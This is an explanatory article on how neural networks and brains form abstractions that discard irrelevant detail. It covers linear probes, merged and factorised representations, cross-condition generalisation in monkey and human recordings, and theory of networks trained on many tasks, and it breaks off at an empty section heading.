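# How learning systems form abstractions that discard irrelevant detail

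## What it means to keep what matters and drop the rest

Abstraction is how a person, an animal or a machine comes to treat different situations as the same in the respects that matter for what it is doing. A toddler who calls both a poodle and a wolfhound "dog" is ignoring differences in size and coat. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) describes abstraction as extracting what holds across instances and discarding incidental detail. In its zebra example, the concept keeps the stripes but drops the zoo where someone saw the animal. Much of the recent evidence about abstraction comes from artificial neural networks, because a researcher can read every number inside one and change any of them to see what happens.

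### Networks, representations and probes

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, usually applies a small extra step such as turning negative values into zero, and passes on a single number. The units are arranged in layers. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the pixel values, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives an answer such as "chair".

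Training starts with random weights. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network usually gets the examples right, and often new ones of the same kind too. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, so researchers need experiments to find out.

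A representation is the pattern of activity that one input produces inside the system, written as a list of numbers, one per unit. The firing rates of a hundred neurons in a monkey's brain can also be a representation. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and three give a point in a room. A thousand give a point in a space no one can picture, but distances and directions follow the same rules there, so we can ask which inputs land close together and which way the point moves when one thing about the input changes.

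To find out whether a representation holds some property, researchers often use a linear probe. They collect the lists of numbers for many inputs, label each list with the property (such as square or circle), and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier computes one weighted sum and checks whether it passes a threshold, which is equivalent to dividing the space with a flat boundary, with squares on one side and circles on the other. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one could work out the shape from raw pixels, so its success would show little about the system under study. If a linear probe succeeds, the property is present in a form that the next layer, which also computes weighted sums, could use directly.

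### Irrelevant to which task?

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses four items as a minimal case in which abstraction can still occur: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Shape and colour are latent variables, meaning that they help to generate the image but the system receives only the image. If the task is to name the shape, changing an item's colour never changes the right answer, so colour is irrelevant. A system abstracts when it ignores irrelevant differences of this kind.

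Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a statistical version of the same idea. They call a variable a nuisance for a task if it affects the data but carries no information about the answer. The two definitions can give different results. If nine in ten squares in the training examples are red, repainting a square still doesn't change the right answer, but colour now helps predict it, so colour is no longer a nuisance by the statistical definition. A system trained on such examples can do well by relying on colour.

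Which details are irrelevant depends on the task. If the task is to identify an object's colour, its shape is a nuisance. Soatto and Chiuso (2014) argue in *Visual Representations* that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data, because the task might depend on a single pixel. They add that many tasks can share one representation if they have the same nuisances, which is what people building general-purpose systems usually hope for.

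Which of the four items are most alike depends on the task, because a task makes some groupings count more than others. If all groupings count equally, every pair is equally alike. There are 16 ways to pick a group from four items, including the empty group and the full one. The red square and the blue square are either both in the group or both out of it in 8 of the 16, and so are the red square and the blue circle. Satosi Watanabe derived the general result in 1969 that any two distinct objects are exactly as similar as any other two, as long as every possible grouping counts equally.

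### Merging and factorising

There are two quite different ways to get the shape task right while not depending on colour.

Merging red and blue items of the same shape discards their colour. Both squares get one representation and both circles get another, so nothing downstream can distinguish a red square from a blue one. A factorised representation keeps colour without letting it interfere with shape. Shape varies along one axis and colour along another at right angles to it, so the four items sit at the corners of a square. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast for groups of neurons, between a clustered geometry that preserves only one variable and a square geometry that preserves both.

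The axes need not belong to individual units. If s stands for shape (1 for square, −1 for circle) and c for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), one unit might output s + c and the other s − c. Each unit then responds to a mixture of the two variables, but the sum of their outputs is 2 for both squares and −2 for both circles, so a linear probe can read the shape as easily as before. The four combinations of shape and colour still form a square, but a rotated one. Bernardi and colleagues point out that such a rotation leaves a linear probe's performance unchanged, which matters because most of the neurons they recorded respond to mixtures.

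The two strategies differ in how many bits of information about the item they keep. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely items takes two such questions (is it square? is it red?), so the item carries 2 bits and its shape carries 1. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is written I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x | z), where H(x) is the uncertainty about x in bits and H(x | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The merged representation gives the shape but not the colour, so its mutual information with the item is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The factorised representation identifies the item fully, so its mutual information with the item is 2 bits.

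The table shows both alongside a third arrangement, labelled "scrambled", in which the first number is the product s × c and the second is c.

| | Merged | Factorised | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Bits about the item | 1 | 2 | 2 |
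| Bits about the shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits about the colour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can a linear probe read the shape? | yes | yes | no |

Achille and Soatto prove a bound that explains the colour row. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the answer, and minimal if no other sufficient representation carries less information about the input. In a sufficient representation, the information about any nuisance is at most the information about the input minus the information the task needs. This bound is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the merged column and 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the factorised column, where colour reaches it. A sufficient representation is free of nuisances exactly when it is minimal, so a training objective that rewards compression, such as the information bottleneck, pushes towards merging.

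Whether that is desirable depends on the next task. Suppose the task changes to naming the colour. The factorised system needs only a new weighted sum that reads the second number. In the merged system, further training of the readout cannot help, because no function of a representation contains more information than the representation itself, and the best available guess is right half the time. Jakovác and Telcs (2026), in *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, call this kind of failure contextual insufficiency. The representation lacks a distinction that the task requires, so the fault is not in the search procedure.

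Bits do not measure how a representation is arranged. The scrambled column matches the factorised column bit for bit, but its two squares sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the circles. Requiring statistically independent components, which is how Achille and Soatto define disentanglement, does not rule out the scrambled column, because the two numbers are independent in both columns. Shani complains more generally that information theory is largely agnostic about how a representation is organised inside. Factorising also has a limit. A linear readout of the factorised square cannot pick out "red square or blue circle", because those two items are at opposite corners.

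### What visual systems seem to do

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, tested whether brains and networks discard details such as an object's pose and background or represent them separately from its identity. They began with existing recordings from monkeys viewing pictures in which the object varied independently of its pose and background. Responses depended less on pose and background in IT, a late stage of the visual pathway, than in V4, a middle stage. The dependence that remained in IT also lay more in directions that did not interfere with object identity.

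They then altered the recorded data on a computer. They rotated the average responses to the different objects so that these overlapped more with the variation caused by pose and background, and left the amount of that variation exactly as it was. A decoder's accuracy at naming the object fell sharply in both areas. So a good part of what makes the object readable is the separation, over and above any deletion. (The manipulation shows what a decoder would lose. It does not show that a monkey relies on the same readout.)

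To test artificial networks, Lindsey and Issa generated 4,000 images from 100 scenes, varying one thing at a time: background, lighting, object pose or camera viewpoint. Trained networks factorised all four more than an untrained one did, but they were less consistent in discarding information. Training typically made networks less sensitive to background and lighting but more sensitive to pose and viewpoint, even though many had learned only to classify objects. Across 12 datasets of brain activity and behaviour from monkeys and humans, the networks that factorised most tended to match the data best. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, so it supports the case for factorising less directly than the rotation experiment does.

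### The triangle that is every triangle

Philosophers have long asked how a mind that encounters only particular things can form a general idea. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must cover right-angled and oblique, equilateral and scalene triangles, and so must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley thought this absurd. He and later David Hume proposed that people do without general ideas. A person thinks of one particular triangle, lets it stand for the rest, and relies only on the features that all triangles share. This leaves open how the person knows which features those are, or which examples to call to mind. Hume attributed the selection to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

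Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that deep convolutional networks, long used to recognise images, supply the missing mechanism for abstraction. Their layers alternate between filter units and pooling units. Filter units respond to a feature at one place and angle, such as a vertical edge near the top left corner. Pooling units take the values of several neighbouring filter units and pass on only the largest, which indicates that there is an edge somewhere in that area. The next filters can then combine edges into corners without depending on each edge's exact position, and further layers combine corners into figures. A chair seen from the front and the same chair seen from above produce very different patterns of pixels, but with each layer their representations move closer together and further from those of tables.

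Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. On this account, the general idea of a triangle is a region in the space of representations, which can contain right-angled and scalene triangles without contradiction. The account also makes abstraction a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that a system must overcome to perform them.

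Deep convolutional networks do some merging and some factorising. Pooling throws away part of the detail about where a feature was, but Buckner cites a 2016 analysis by Hong and colleagues which found that the deepest layers held the most accessible information about nuisance variables. Buckner uses this surviving detail to answer Hume. With extra generating layers, a network can start from the abstract representation of a chair and produce pictures of particular chairs in particular poses.

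The proposal has gaps, some of which Buckner concedes. Barely visible changes to an image may flip a network's answer, so a network can tolerate changes in pose and position yet still respond to details no human would consider relevant. It is also unclear whether filtering and pooling could ever capture properties such as number or logical validity. Finally, the mechanism explains how a network discards detail, but in the standard case the network learns which detail to discard from labels that people supply.

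### Formation, detection, use

One question to ask of any system that appears to have abstracted is how the abstraction formed. Designers may build it in, as with pooling, labels may force it, or it may come from a more general pressure during learning. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of linear networks, finds that requiring robustness to noise in the weights favours task-specific representations, while requiring robustness to noise in the input does not.

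Right answers are weak evidence that a system has formed an abstraction, because the representations in the merged, factorised and scrambled columns can all produce them. The same study reshaped the middle layer of a small network that reads handwritten digits without changing its answers on the training images. Researchers therefore test the representation itself. They may train a probe for shape on red items and test it on blue ones, which is the idea behind cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). In the scrambled column, this probe gets every blue item wrong. They may also use the parallelism score, which measures whether the step from circle to square points the same way in both colours. A probe shows only that information is available, so some experimenters also change the representation in the running system and check whether the output changes to match, which tests whether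 the system uses that information.

Whether an abstraction helps on a new task depends on what is new. A system trained to name shapes can name the shape of a green square, even if it never saw green in training, as long as its merged representation extends to that colour. Naming the square's colour, however, requires detail that the original task gave the system no reason to keep.

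## Monkeys and patients who infer a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues gave two rhesus monkeys a task that depended on a hidden context, which, unlike an item's shape or colour, no single image shows. They looked for signs of this context in the activity of the monkeys' neurons.

A monkey held down a button and looked at one of four familiar fractal patterns. The correct response was to release the button for two of the patterns and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses earned a drink for two of the four patterns, and for the others they only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct response to every pattern reversed, and so did the reward for two of them. After another 50 to 70 trials, the original rules returned. Bernardi and colleagues call the two sets of rules contexts. Trials in the same context have nothing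 in common except that they occur close together in time.

On the first trial after a switch the monkeys did much worse than chance, because they were still following the old rule. An animal that had learned each pattern's response separately would then have made the same mistake on each of the other three patterns. These monkeys scored above chance on them, although they had not yet seen them under the new rule, and soon settled at about 90 per cent correct. (A coloured frame did mark the context on a tenth of the trials, but never in the first five after a switch, and the researchers left those trials out of the analysis.)

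The monkey needs to know both the pattern and the context to respond correctly. If we code one pair of patterns as 1 and the other as −1, and code the two contexts the same way, the correct response is the product of the two numbers. This has the same form as picking out "red square or blue circle", which a linear readout cannot do when the four items form a factorised square. So keeping context separate from the pattern helps the monkey in this task, but it also needs a representation in which the two can combine.

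### Three measures of a layout

Four patterns in two contexts make eight conditions, each represented by a point in the space of neural activity. There are 35 ways to split these points into two groups of four. Three of the splits correspond to context, reward and response, while most of the others don't correspond to any recognizable variable.

In ordinary decoding, a researcher trains a linear probe on some trials from all eight conditions and tests it on other trials from those conditions. Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of such probes averaged over all 35 splits. When this average is high, a simple readout can produce many different responses from the same activity.

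Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) holds out whole conditions instead of single trials. To measure it for context, Bernardi and colleagues trained the probe on three conditions from each context and tested it on the two left over. They averaged the result over all 16 choices of held-out conditions.

The parallelism score needs no probe. To compute it, the researchers paired each condition on one side of a split with a condition on the other side and drew an arrow between their average activities. The score is the average cosine of the six angles between the four resulting arrows. Nobody knows beforehand which pairing is right, so the researchers computed the score for all 24 pairings and kept the highest.

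All three measures need a baseline. For ordinary decoding and the parallelism score, Bernardi and colleagues shuffled the trials' condition labels. For CCGP they used a more demanding comparison. They repeatedly moved each condition's cluster of trials to a random place, keeping the overall spread the same, and measured CCGP again. A probe can usually still read context from such a random layout, but the conditions' positions are unrelated to one another. Bernardi and colleagues counted a variable as abstract only if its CCGP was clearly higher than in these random layouts.

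Each of the four coloured shapes can be placed at the point (s, c, k × s × c). As before, s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The value of k sets how far the layout bends out of a flat plane. With k = 0, the items form the factorised square. With k = 1, they sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, each equally far from the other three. Random placement gives roughly this layout when there are many neurons.

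The arrow from circle to square is (2, 0, 2k) for red items and (2, 0, −2k) for blue ones. The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). This is 1 for the flat square and 0 for the tetrahedron. For a slightly bent square with k = 0.3, it is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83. (Pairing the red square with the blue circle instead gives 0 whatever k is, so that pairing never wins.)

To measure CCGP, we train a probe for shape on the red items and test it on the blue ones. The probe's boundary runs halfway between the red square and the red circle, so it adds k times the third coordinate to the first and classifies an item as a square if the sum is positive. The blue square then scores 1 − k² and the blue circle scores −(1 − k²). With k = 0.3, these scores are 0.91 and −0.91, and the probe classifies both items correctly. In the tetrahedron, both scores are 0, so the blue items lie on the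 boundary and the probe performs at chance.

Four items can be split evenly in three ways: by shape, by colour, or by grouping the red square with the blue circle and the other two items together. Even a slight bend makes the third split readable, because the third coordinate then differs between the two groups. The values in the table are for negligible noise, with an unreadable split counted as 0.5.

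| | Merged | Flat square | Bent square (k = 0.3) | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score for shape | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| CCGP for shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Readable splits, out of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The bent square generalises like the flat one and separates as many groupings as the tetrahedron. However, it is sensitive to noise, because its extra grouping is separated by a gap of 0.6, compared with 2 for shape.

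The parallelism score and CCGP usually agree, but not always. Two arrows can be perfectly parallel while one is much shorter than the other. A probe trained on the points at the ends of the long arrow then does poorly on those at the ends of the short one, because they are noisy and close together.

### What the monkeys' neurons showed

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons after the animals had mastered the task. Of these, 629 were in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe essential for memory. Another 414 were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, two frontal areas where earlier work had found signals about rules.

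They looked first at the 0.9 seconds before a new pattern could affect these neurons, when the monkey might be holding the context in mind. A probe could read most of the 35 splits in every area, but very few had a CCGP above the baseline. CCGP was above the baseline in all three areas for context and the previous trial's reward. For the previous response, it was above the baseline only in the two frontal areas, although an ordinary probe could also read that response in the hippocampus.

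The layout resembled the bent square. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate. The researchers simulated perfectly factorised layouts with the same CCGP, 100 for each area, and every one had a lower shattering dimensionality than the real data. Merging would not explain the result either. A test that looked only for clustering would have found context to be abstract in the hippocampus alone and missed it in both frontal areas. (Artificial networks that the team trained developed a similar geometry.)

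Two recordings provide the clearest argument against relying on ordinary decoding. Before a pattern appeared, a probe decoded context from the anterior cingulate with about 90 per cent accuracy, and CCGP was about 0.8. After a pattern appeared, a probe decoded context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with the same accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. Decoding accuracy alone would suggest that the two areas represented context equally well. With enough neurons and little enough noise, a probe can separate almost any grouping of a few conditions, including groupings that mean nothing to the animal.

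Bernardi and colleagues also compared trials that the monkeys got right with trials they got wrong. CCGP for context was lower before errors in all three areas, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. They report that these drops were not significant, but this is because the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP. The data link errors to a poorer context signal, but they do not show that the signal loses its geometry while keeping its information.

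### Patients who worked it out, and patients who did not

The monkeys were already experts when they were recorded, so the recordings could not show how the layout formed. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from people while they were learning a similar task. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

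The 17 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. They saw four pictures, such as a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car, and pressed left or right for each. A correct answer earned 25 or 5 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reversed without notice. The researchers excluded 6 of the 42 sessions because the patient had failed to learn the basic associations. The remaining 36 sessions provided recordings from 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus and the rest in the amygdala, the ventral temporal cortex (a late stage of the visual pathway) and three areas of the medial frontal cortex.

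In some sessions, the patient inferred from a single error that the context had switched, and then answered correctly for the next picture. In others, the patient relearned the pictures one by one. Patients performed well by the end of both kinds of session, so the researchers could compare patients who knew all the right answers but differed in whether they inferred the context.

In the hippocampus, context and the grouping of the pictures into two pairs by shared response were both abstract only in the sessions with inference. Shattering dimensionality also rose, from 0.57 to 0.62, which fits a bent layout better than a flat one. No other area represented several variables abstractly at once. The ventral temporal cortex represented the pictures very well, but its layout did not become more abstract when patients could infer the context.

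The main change in the hippocampus was in how information was arranged. Courellis reports that a probe could tell any two pictures apart about equally well in both kinds of session (73 against 76 per cent accuracy), and could tell the two contexts apart for a single picture about equally well too (63 against 67 per cent). In sessions without inference, though, the difference between contexts pointed in different directions for different pictures, so a probe trained to tell the contexts apart using the picture of the person failed on the picture of the fruit. In sessions with inference, the directions lined up. Individual neurons changed similarly. Where a change of context had raised a neuron's firing for some pictures and lowered it for others, it now tended to shift firing the same way for all four. Nothing suggests that the hippocampus discarded the pictures to obtain the context. Both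 were already represented before learning, but mixed together, and they became more separate as the patients learned.

Average firing in the hippocampus was also 60 per cent lower in the sessions with inference. Without a few unusually active sessions, the gap shrinks to 32 per cent and the geometry stays the same. Courellis also removed every neuron that individually responded to context, and context could still be read from the rest in an abstract form.

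### Being told what matters

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient that some pictures share an answer and usually change together, and advised them to "pay attention to which images go together". The next session began a few minutes later with four new pictures. Five patients who had not inferred the context before now did so. Four still did not, and three had been doing it from the start. (The remaining five did not perform well enough in both sessions for comparison.)

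The hippocampus of the five patients who changed now represented context in an abstract form. The four who did not change showed no sign of this, though they had heard the same advice and knew the right answers. In the three early inferrers, the parallelism score for context was above chance in both sessions. The representation that people reached after a few sentences of advice therefore looked much like the one others had reached by trial and error.

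These groups are very small. In the five patients who changed, the hippocampal sample was 75 neurons in one session and 93 in the other, and CCGP for context was only just significantly above its baseline (p = 0.047). In the three early inferrers, it was not significantly above baseline. Every patient received the advice, so there was no control group that repeated the task without it, and some of the five might have inferred the context unaided. Still, the experiment gives unusually direct evidence about what decides which details are irrelevant, because a person told the patients which regularity to look for and some of them could use that advice.

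The human and monkey results disagree about where the brain represents abstract context. Highly trained monkeys had it in all three areas recorded, while humans had it only in the hippocampus, out of six areas that did not include the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Courellis suggests that the representation may begin in the hippocampus and spread to the frontal cortex with long practice, which would explain the monkey results, but nobody has yet followed one brain through both stages.

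In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared two pictures according to a question such as "Bigger?". They found 597 neurons that responded to particular pictures and 200 that responded to the question, with little overlap. Only 50 responded to a specific combination of picture and question. This layout is also factorised, but its axes line up with individual neurons, whereas in Courellis's data they were spread across many neurons. The tasks may account for some of the difference, since Bausch and colleagues showed the context on the screen and chose pictures that already drove particular neurons strongly. Their strict threshold for counting a neuron as responsive would also miss neurons with weak mixed responses.

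### A map that comes out backwards

Context has two values, whereas position on a screen varies continuously, and several objects can each have a position at the same time. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) applied CCGP to position in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase one of two fleeing squares. The same neurons often tracked the player's own marker, the square the player later caught and the square that got away. In six patients, the researchers also tracked gaze.

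They trained a probe to tell left from right using activity related to one of these positions, then tested it on activity related to another. Chance performance is 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| Own marker | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Own marker | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Own marker | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not distinguishable from chance) |

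A rule for reading the player's own position also works for the prey being chased, and a rule for reading gaze works for both. A rule for gaze gives nothing usable about the position of the unchosen prey. A rule for the player's position or the chosen prey gives the wrong answer more often than not, because left and right are swapped. Chericoni and colleagues compare the maps of the chosen and unchosen prey to photographic negatives and count this as generalisation along an inverted axis. The maps are certainly related in a consistent way, but a downstream neuron with fixed weights would get the position of the unchosen prey wrong about as often as it got the chosen one right, unless another signal flipped the sign. The scrambled arrangement of coloured shapes is the extreme case of this inversion, with a parallelism score of −1.

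The study also shows that a close linear relation between two representations does not guarantee high CCGP. The maps for the two prey had the closest linear relation of all the pairs tested, and predicting one from the other accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in held-out positions. But this pair had the lowest CCGP, because a linear transformation can include a reversal.

The chase could produce some of the pattern, because a player pursuing one prey stays near it and looks at it, while the other prey may well be on the opposite side of the screen. A neuron that tracked only the player's marker would seem to track the chosen prey too, and to track the unchosen prey in reverse. The researchers' model of single neurons accounts for such correlations, but the probe used firing rates averaged over the times when an agent was in each part of the screen, and averaging alone does not remove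 them. The researchers acknowledge that gaze and the agents' positions were closely linked. A version of the task in which the two prey moved independently of the player would show how much of the inversion comes from the hippocampus.

### From readable to used

In all these experiments, the held-out conditions are new only to the probe. The subjects had already encountered them, and the monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a probe's success on held-out conditions is a good guide to the animal's success in new situations, but they say this may not always hold. They also note that a monkey could infer a switch without representing context at all, by memorising a large table of which trials follow which. The recordings show that an abstract representation of context was available, and the error trials suggest that it accompanied good performance,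 but the animal could still have chosen its responses some other way.

A low CCGP is just as easy to over-interpret. It means that one weighted sum does not work across conditions. In the patients who failed to infer, context affected the hippocampus differently for each picture, so a readout that first identified the picture could have recovered the context. The brain is not limited to one weighted sum, because its neurons feed into further layers of neurons. Both teams also pooled neurons from different sessions and different individuals as if they had been recorded at the same time. Pooling discards most of the moment-to-moment coordination between neurons, and that coordination could make a variable easier or harder to read in a living brain.

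Stronger evidence would come from interfering with the neurons. The University of Bonn (2026), announcing the work by Bausch and colleagues, says an important next step is to test whether disrupting the interaction between picture and context neurons stops a person from retrieving the right memory or making the right decision. Bernardi and colleagues describe another test that needs no intervention. Researchers would give an animal that already knows both contexts a new visual cue for each one, but show each cue with only three of the four patterns. If the animal relies on an abstract context, it should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth pattern.

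## Networks trained on many tasks at once

The recordings from monkeys and patients show abstract layouts in the brain but not what produces them. Few experiments have trained animals on more than a couple of tasks, so it is hard to tell how the range of tasks affects the layout. Artificial networks are easier to study because a researcher can train many from scratch and change only the list of tasks. Johnston and Fusi (2023) did this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* to test whether abstraction comes from having to sort the same things in many different ways.

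### Five variables and a list of questions

Each item in their experiment is a set of five numbers, the latent variables. For a berry, these might stand for colour, size and firmness, among other properties. A first network scrambles the five numbers into the activity of 500 units. Johnston and Fusi trained it to spread the items over as many dimensions as possible without losing information about them. Only about 4 per cent of its units respond to any one item, and the activity extends over roughly 190 dimensions. This resembles the tetrahedron of coloured shapes on a larger scale, so a linear probe trained in one region of the space is little use in another.

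A second network receives only this scrambled activity and learns to answer P yes-or-no questions about each item. Each question is whether a random weighted sum of the five variables is above zero, so a flat boundary separates the "yes" items from the "no" items. After training, Johnston and Fusi examined the 50 units in the layer just before the answers.

They used two tests closely related to CCGP. In both, they split the space of items into random halves, trained a readout on one half and tested it on the other. In the first test, the readout is a linear probe for a new yes-or-no question, and chance accuracy is 50 per cent. In the second, it is a linear formula that estimates the five variables themselves. This test is scored by r², the share of the variables' variation that the estimates account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second test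 is stricter because a slight bend in the layout can make the estimates inaccurate even if every item stays on the correct side of a boundary.

A network trained on one question arranged all the items along a single direction, with the yes items at one end and the no items at the other. It discarded most of the other information, so probes for new questions did poorly even in the half where they were trained. With two questions, the items lay on a plane whose axes were two weighted sums of the variables, which still held too little information for most new questions. Once there were more questions than variables, probe accuracy and r² both rose close to their maximum. Probe accuracy passed 90 per cent with 8 questions, and r² passed 0.8 with 9.

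Training the network on 10 questions also made new questions quick to learn. A probe trained on only a few examples of a new question did nearly as well using the network's activity as using the five latent variables directly. This held even when all the training examples came from one half of the space and the test items from the other.

Yes-or-no answers can teach a network the amounts of five variables because the answers jointly contain a lot of information. Five boundaries through the centre of a five-dimensional space divide it into 32 regions, and ten divide it into 512, so ten answers identify an item's direction from the centre fairly precisely, though not its distance. With five bell-curve variables, knowing the direction exactly would be enough for an r² of about 0.9. A network could therefore score just above 0.8 using only information contained in the answers.

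A linear readout of the scrambled input could already answer every training question, so the network didn't need to rearrange it. Johnston and Fusi explain the rearrangement by the overlap between questions. For example, if two questions measure directions that are 60 degrees apart, their answers agree on two thirds of the items. Because of such overlaps, the answers to P questions about D variables vary mainly along P or D directions, whichever is smaller. Training strengthens the network activity that matches the answers, so with 15 questions about five variables it builds up activity along about five directions, which follow the latent variables. The argument is approximate and works less well when there are few variables.

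The effect survived several changes that made the training less tidy, although some of them raised the number of questions required.

| Training | Questions needed for 90% on new questions | Questions needed for r² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of yes and no answers | 9 | 9 |
| Each question applies to only half the space | 14 | 14 |
| Only one answer given per item | 11 | 14 |

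Abstract layouts also formed when the network learned around ten tasks from rewards instead of correct answers, and when the input was pictures of chairs or simple shapes that a trained image classifier had already processed. Probes for new questions still generalised among chairs of styles left out of training, but estimates of the exact variables generalised less well.

### A proof for a small network

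These are experimental results, and they leave open whether an abstract layout is the best solution or merely one that training often finds. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved that it is the best solution in a simplified case. Their network has one hidden layer between input and output. For each input x it must produce a list of labels y, each coded as 1 or −1. Training minimises the loss

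E = Σ ‖y − W₂φ(W₁x + b)‖² + λ₁(‖W₁‖² + ‖b‖²) + λ₂‖W₂‖²

where the sum runs over all the training items. W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, b is a set of constants added to the hidden units' inputs, and φ is the extra step each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. The first term measures the error. The other two penalise large weights, by amounts that λ₁ and λ₂ set. The penalty is essential to the result. A tetrahedron and a square both let the output layer read the labels perfectly, so a loss that counted only errors would have no reason to favour one over the other.

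Minimising this loss over the weights directly is awkward, partly because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, as when two hidden units are swapped. Wang and colleagues instead describe each hidden unit by the pattern of inputs it receives across the training items. Once these patterns are fixed, formulas give the smallest weights that produce them and the best output weights to go with them. The loss then depends only on the distribution over activity patterns, meaning which patterns occur and how much of each there is.

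This step helps because the new loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any distribution that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. The mathematics allows some distributions that no finite network could produce, but Wang and colleagues show that a network with as few as two hidden units per label can reach the optimum.

They found that every global minimum gives the same similarities between items. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the hidden representations of two items and d is the number of labels, then

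rᵢ · rⱼ = β(d + yᵢ · yⱼ)

where β is a positive constant, as long as the weight penalty is small enough. We can apply this to the four coloured shapes, for a network that has to name both shape and colour. An item's product with itself is 4β. Its product with an item that shares one label is 2β, and with an item that shares neither it is 0. The squared distance between two items is the sum of their products with themselves minus twice their product with each other. This comes to 4β for items that differ in one label and 8β for items that differ in both. Since 8β = 4β + 4β, Pythagoras's theorem gives a right angle at every corner, and the four items form a perfect square with a parallelism score of 1. With more labels, the items sit at the corners of a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

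If the training items include several red squares of different sizes, the network gives them all exactly the same representation at every global minimum. It factorises shape and colour, which it has labels for, and discards size, which it has no labels for. Here the tasks determine both which details the network represents separately and which it discards.

How single units respond depends on φ. If φ turns negative values into zero, each active unit responds to one value of one label, such as red. If φ treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, most units respond to mixtures. The geometry is abstract in both cases. This may be one reason Bausch and colleagues found largely separate neurons for picture and question in human patients, while Courellis found context spread across many neurons.

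The proof makes three main assumptions: the labels are the latent variables, every combination of labels occurs equally often, and the inputs are unstructured, meaning that no two items look more alike than any other two. Wang and colleagues relaxed the third assumption to allow inputs that are more alike when they share labels. The result is no longer guaranteed if the inputs vary more in ways unrelated to the labels than in ways related to them, which could easily be true of photographs. They also allowed labels of unequal scale, which stretch the square into a rectangle, and extended the result to two broad families of φ, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer. They did not relax the first two assumptions.

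The paper's result for deeper networks is weaker. An abstract layout is a strict local minimum, meaning that small changes to it increase the loss, but a very different layout might have a lower loss. The paper also reports an abstract layout at the last time step of a recurrent network, which receives its input step by step and carries activity forward. Even in the basic case, the theorem describes the best solutions but does not show that training reaches them. In simulations, ordinary training did bring the parallelism score close to 1, although abstraction can rise and then fall during training.

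In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) divided a network's hidden layer into groups of competing units, where only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. They proved that if such a network solves enough different tasks perfectly, each group represents one latent variable and each unit represents one of its values. Training a network to solve the tasks perfectly is difficult. With five variables of five values each and 30 tasks, three of their five training runs succeeded.

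### Evidence that arrives over time

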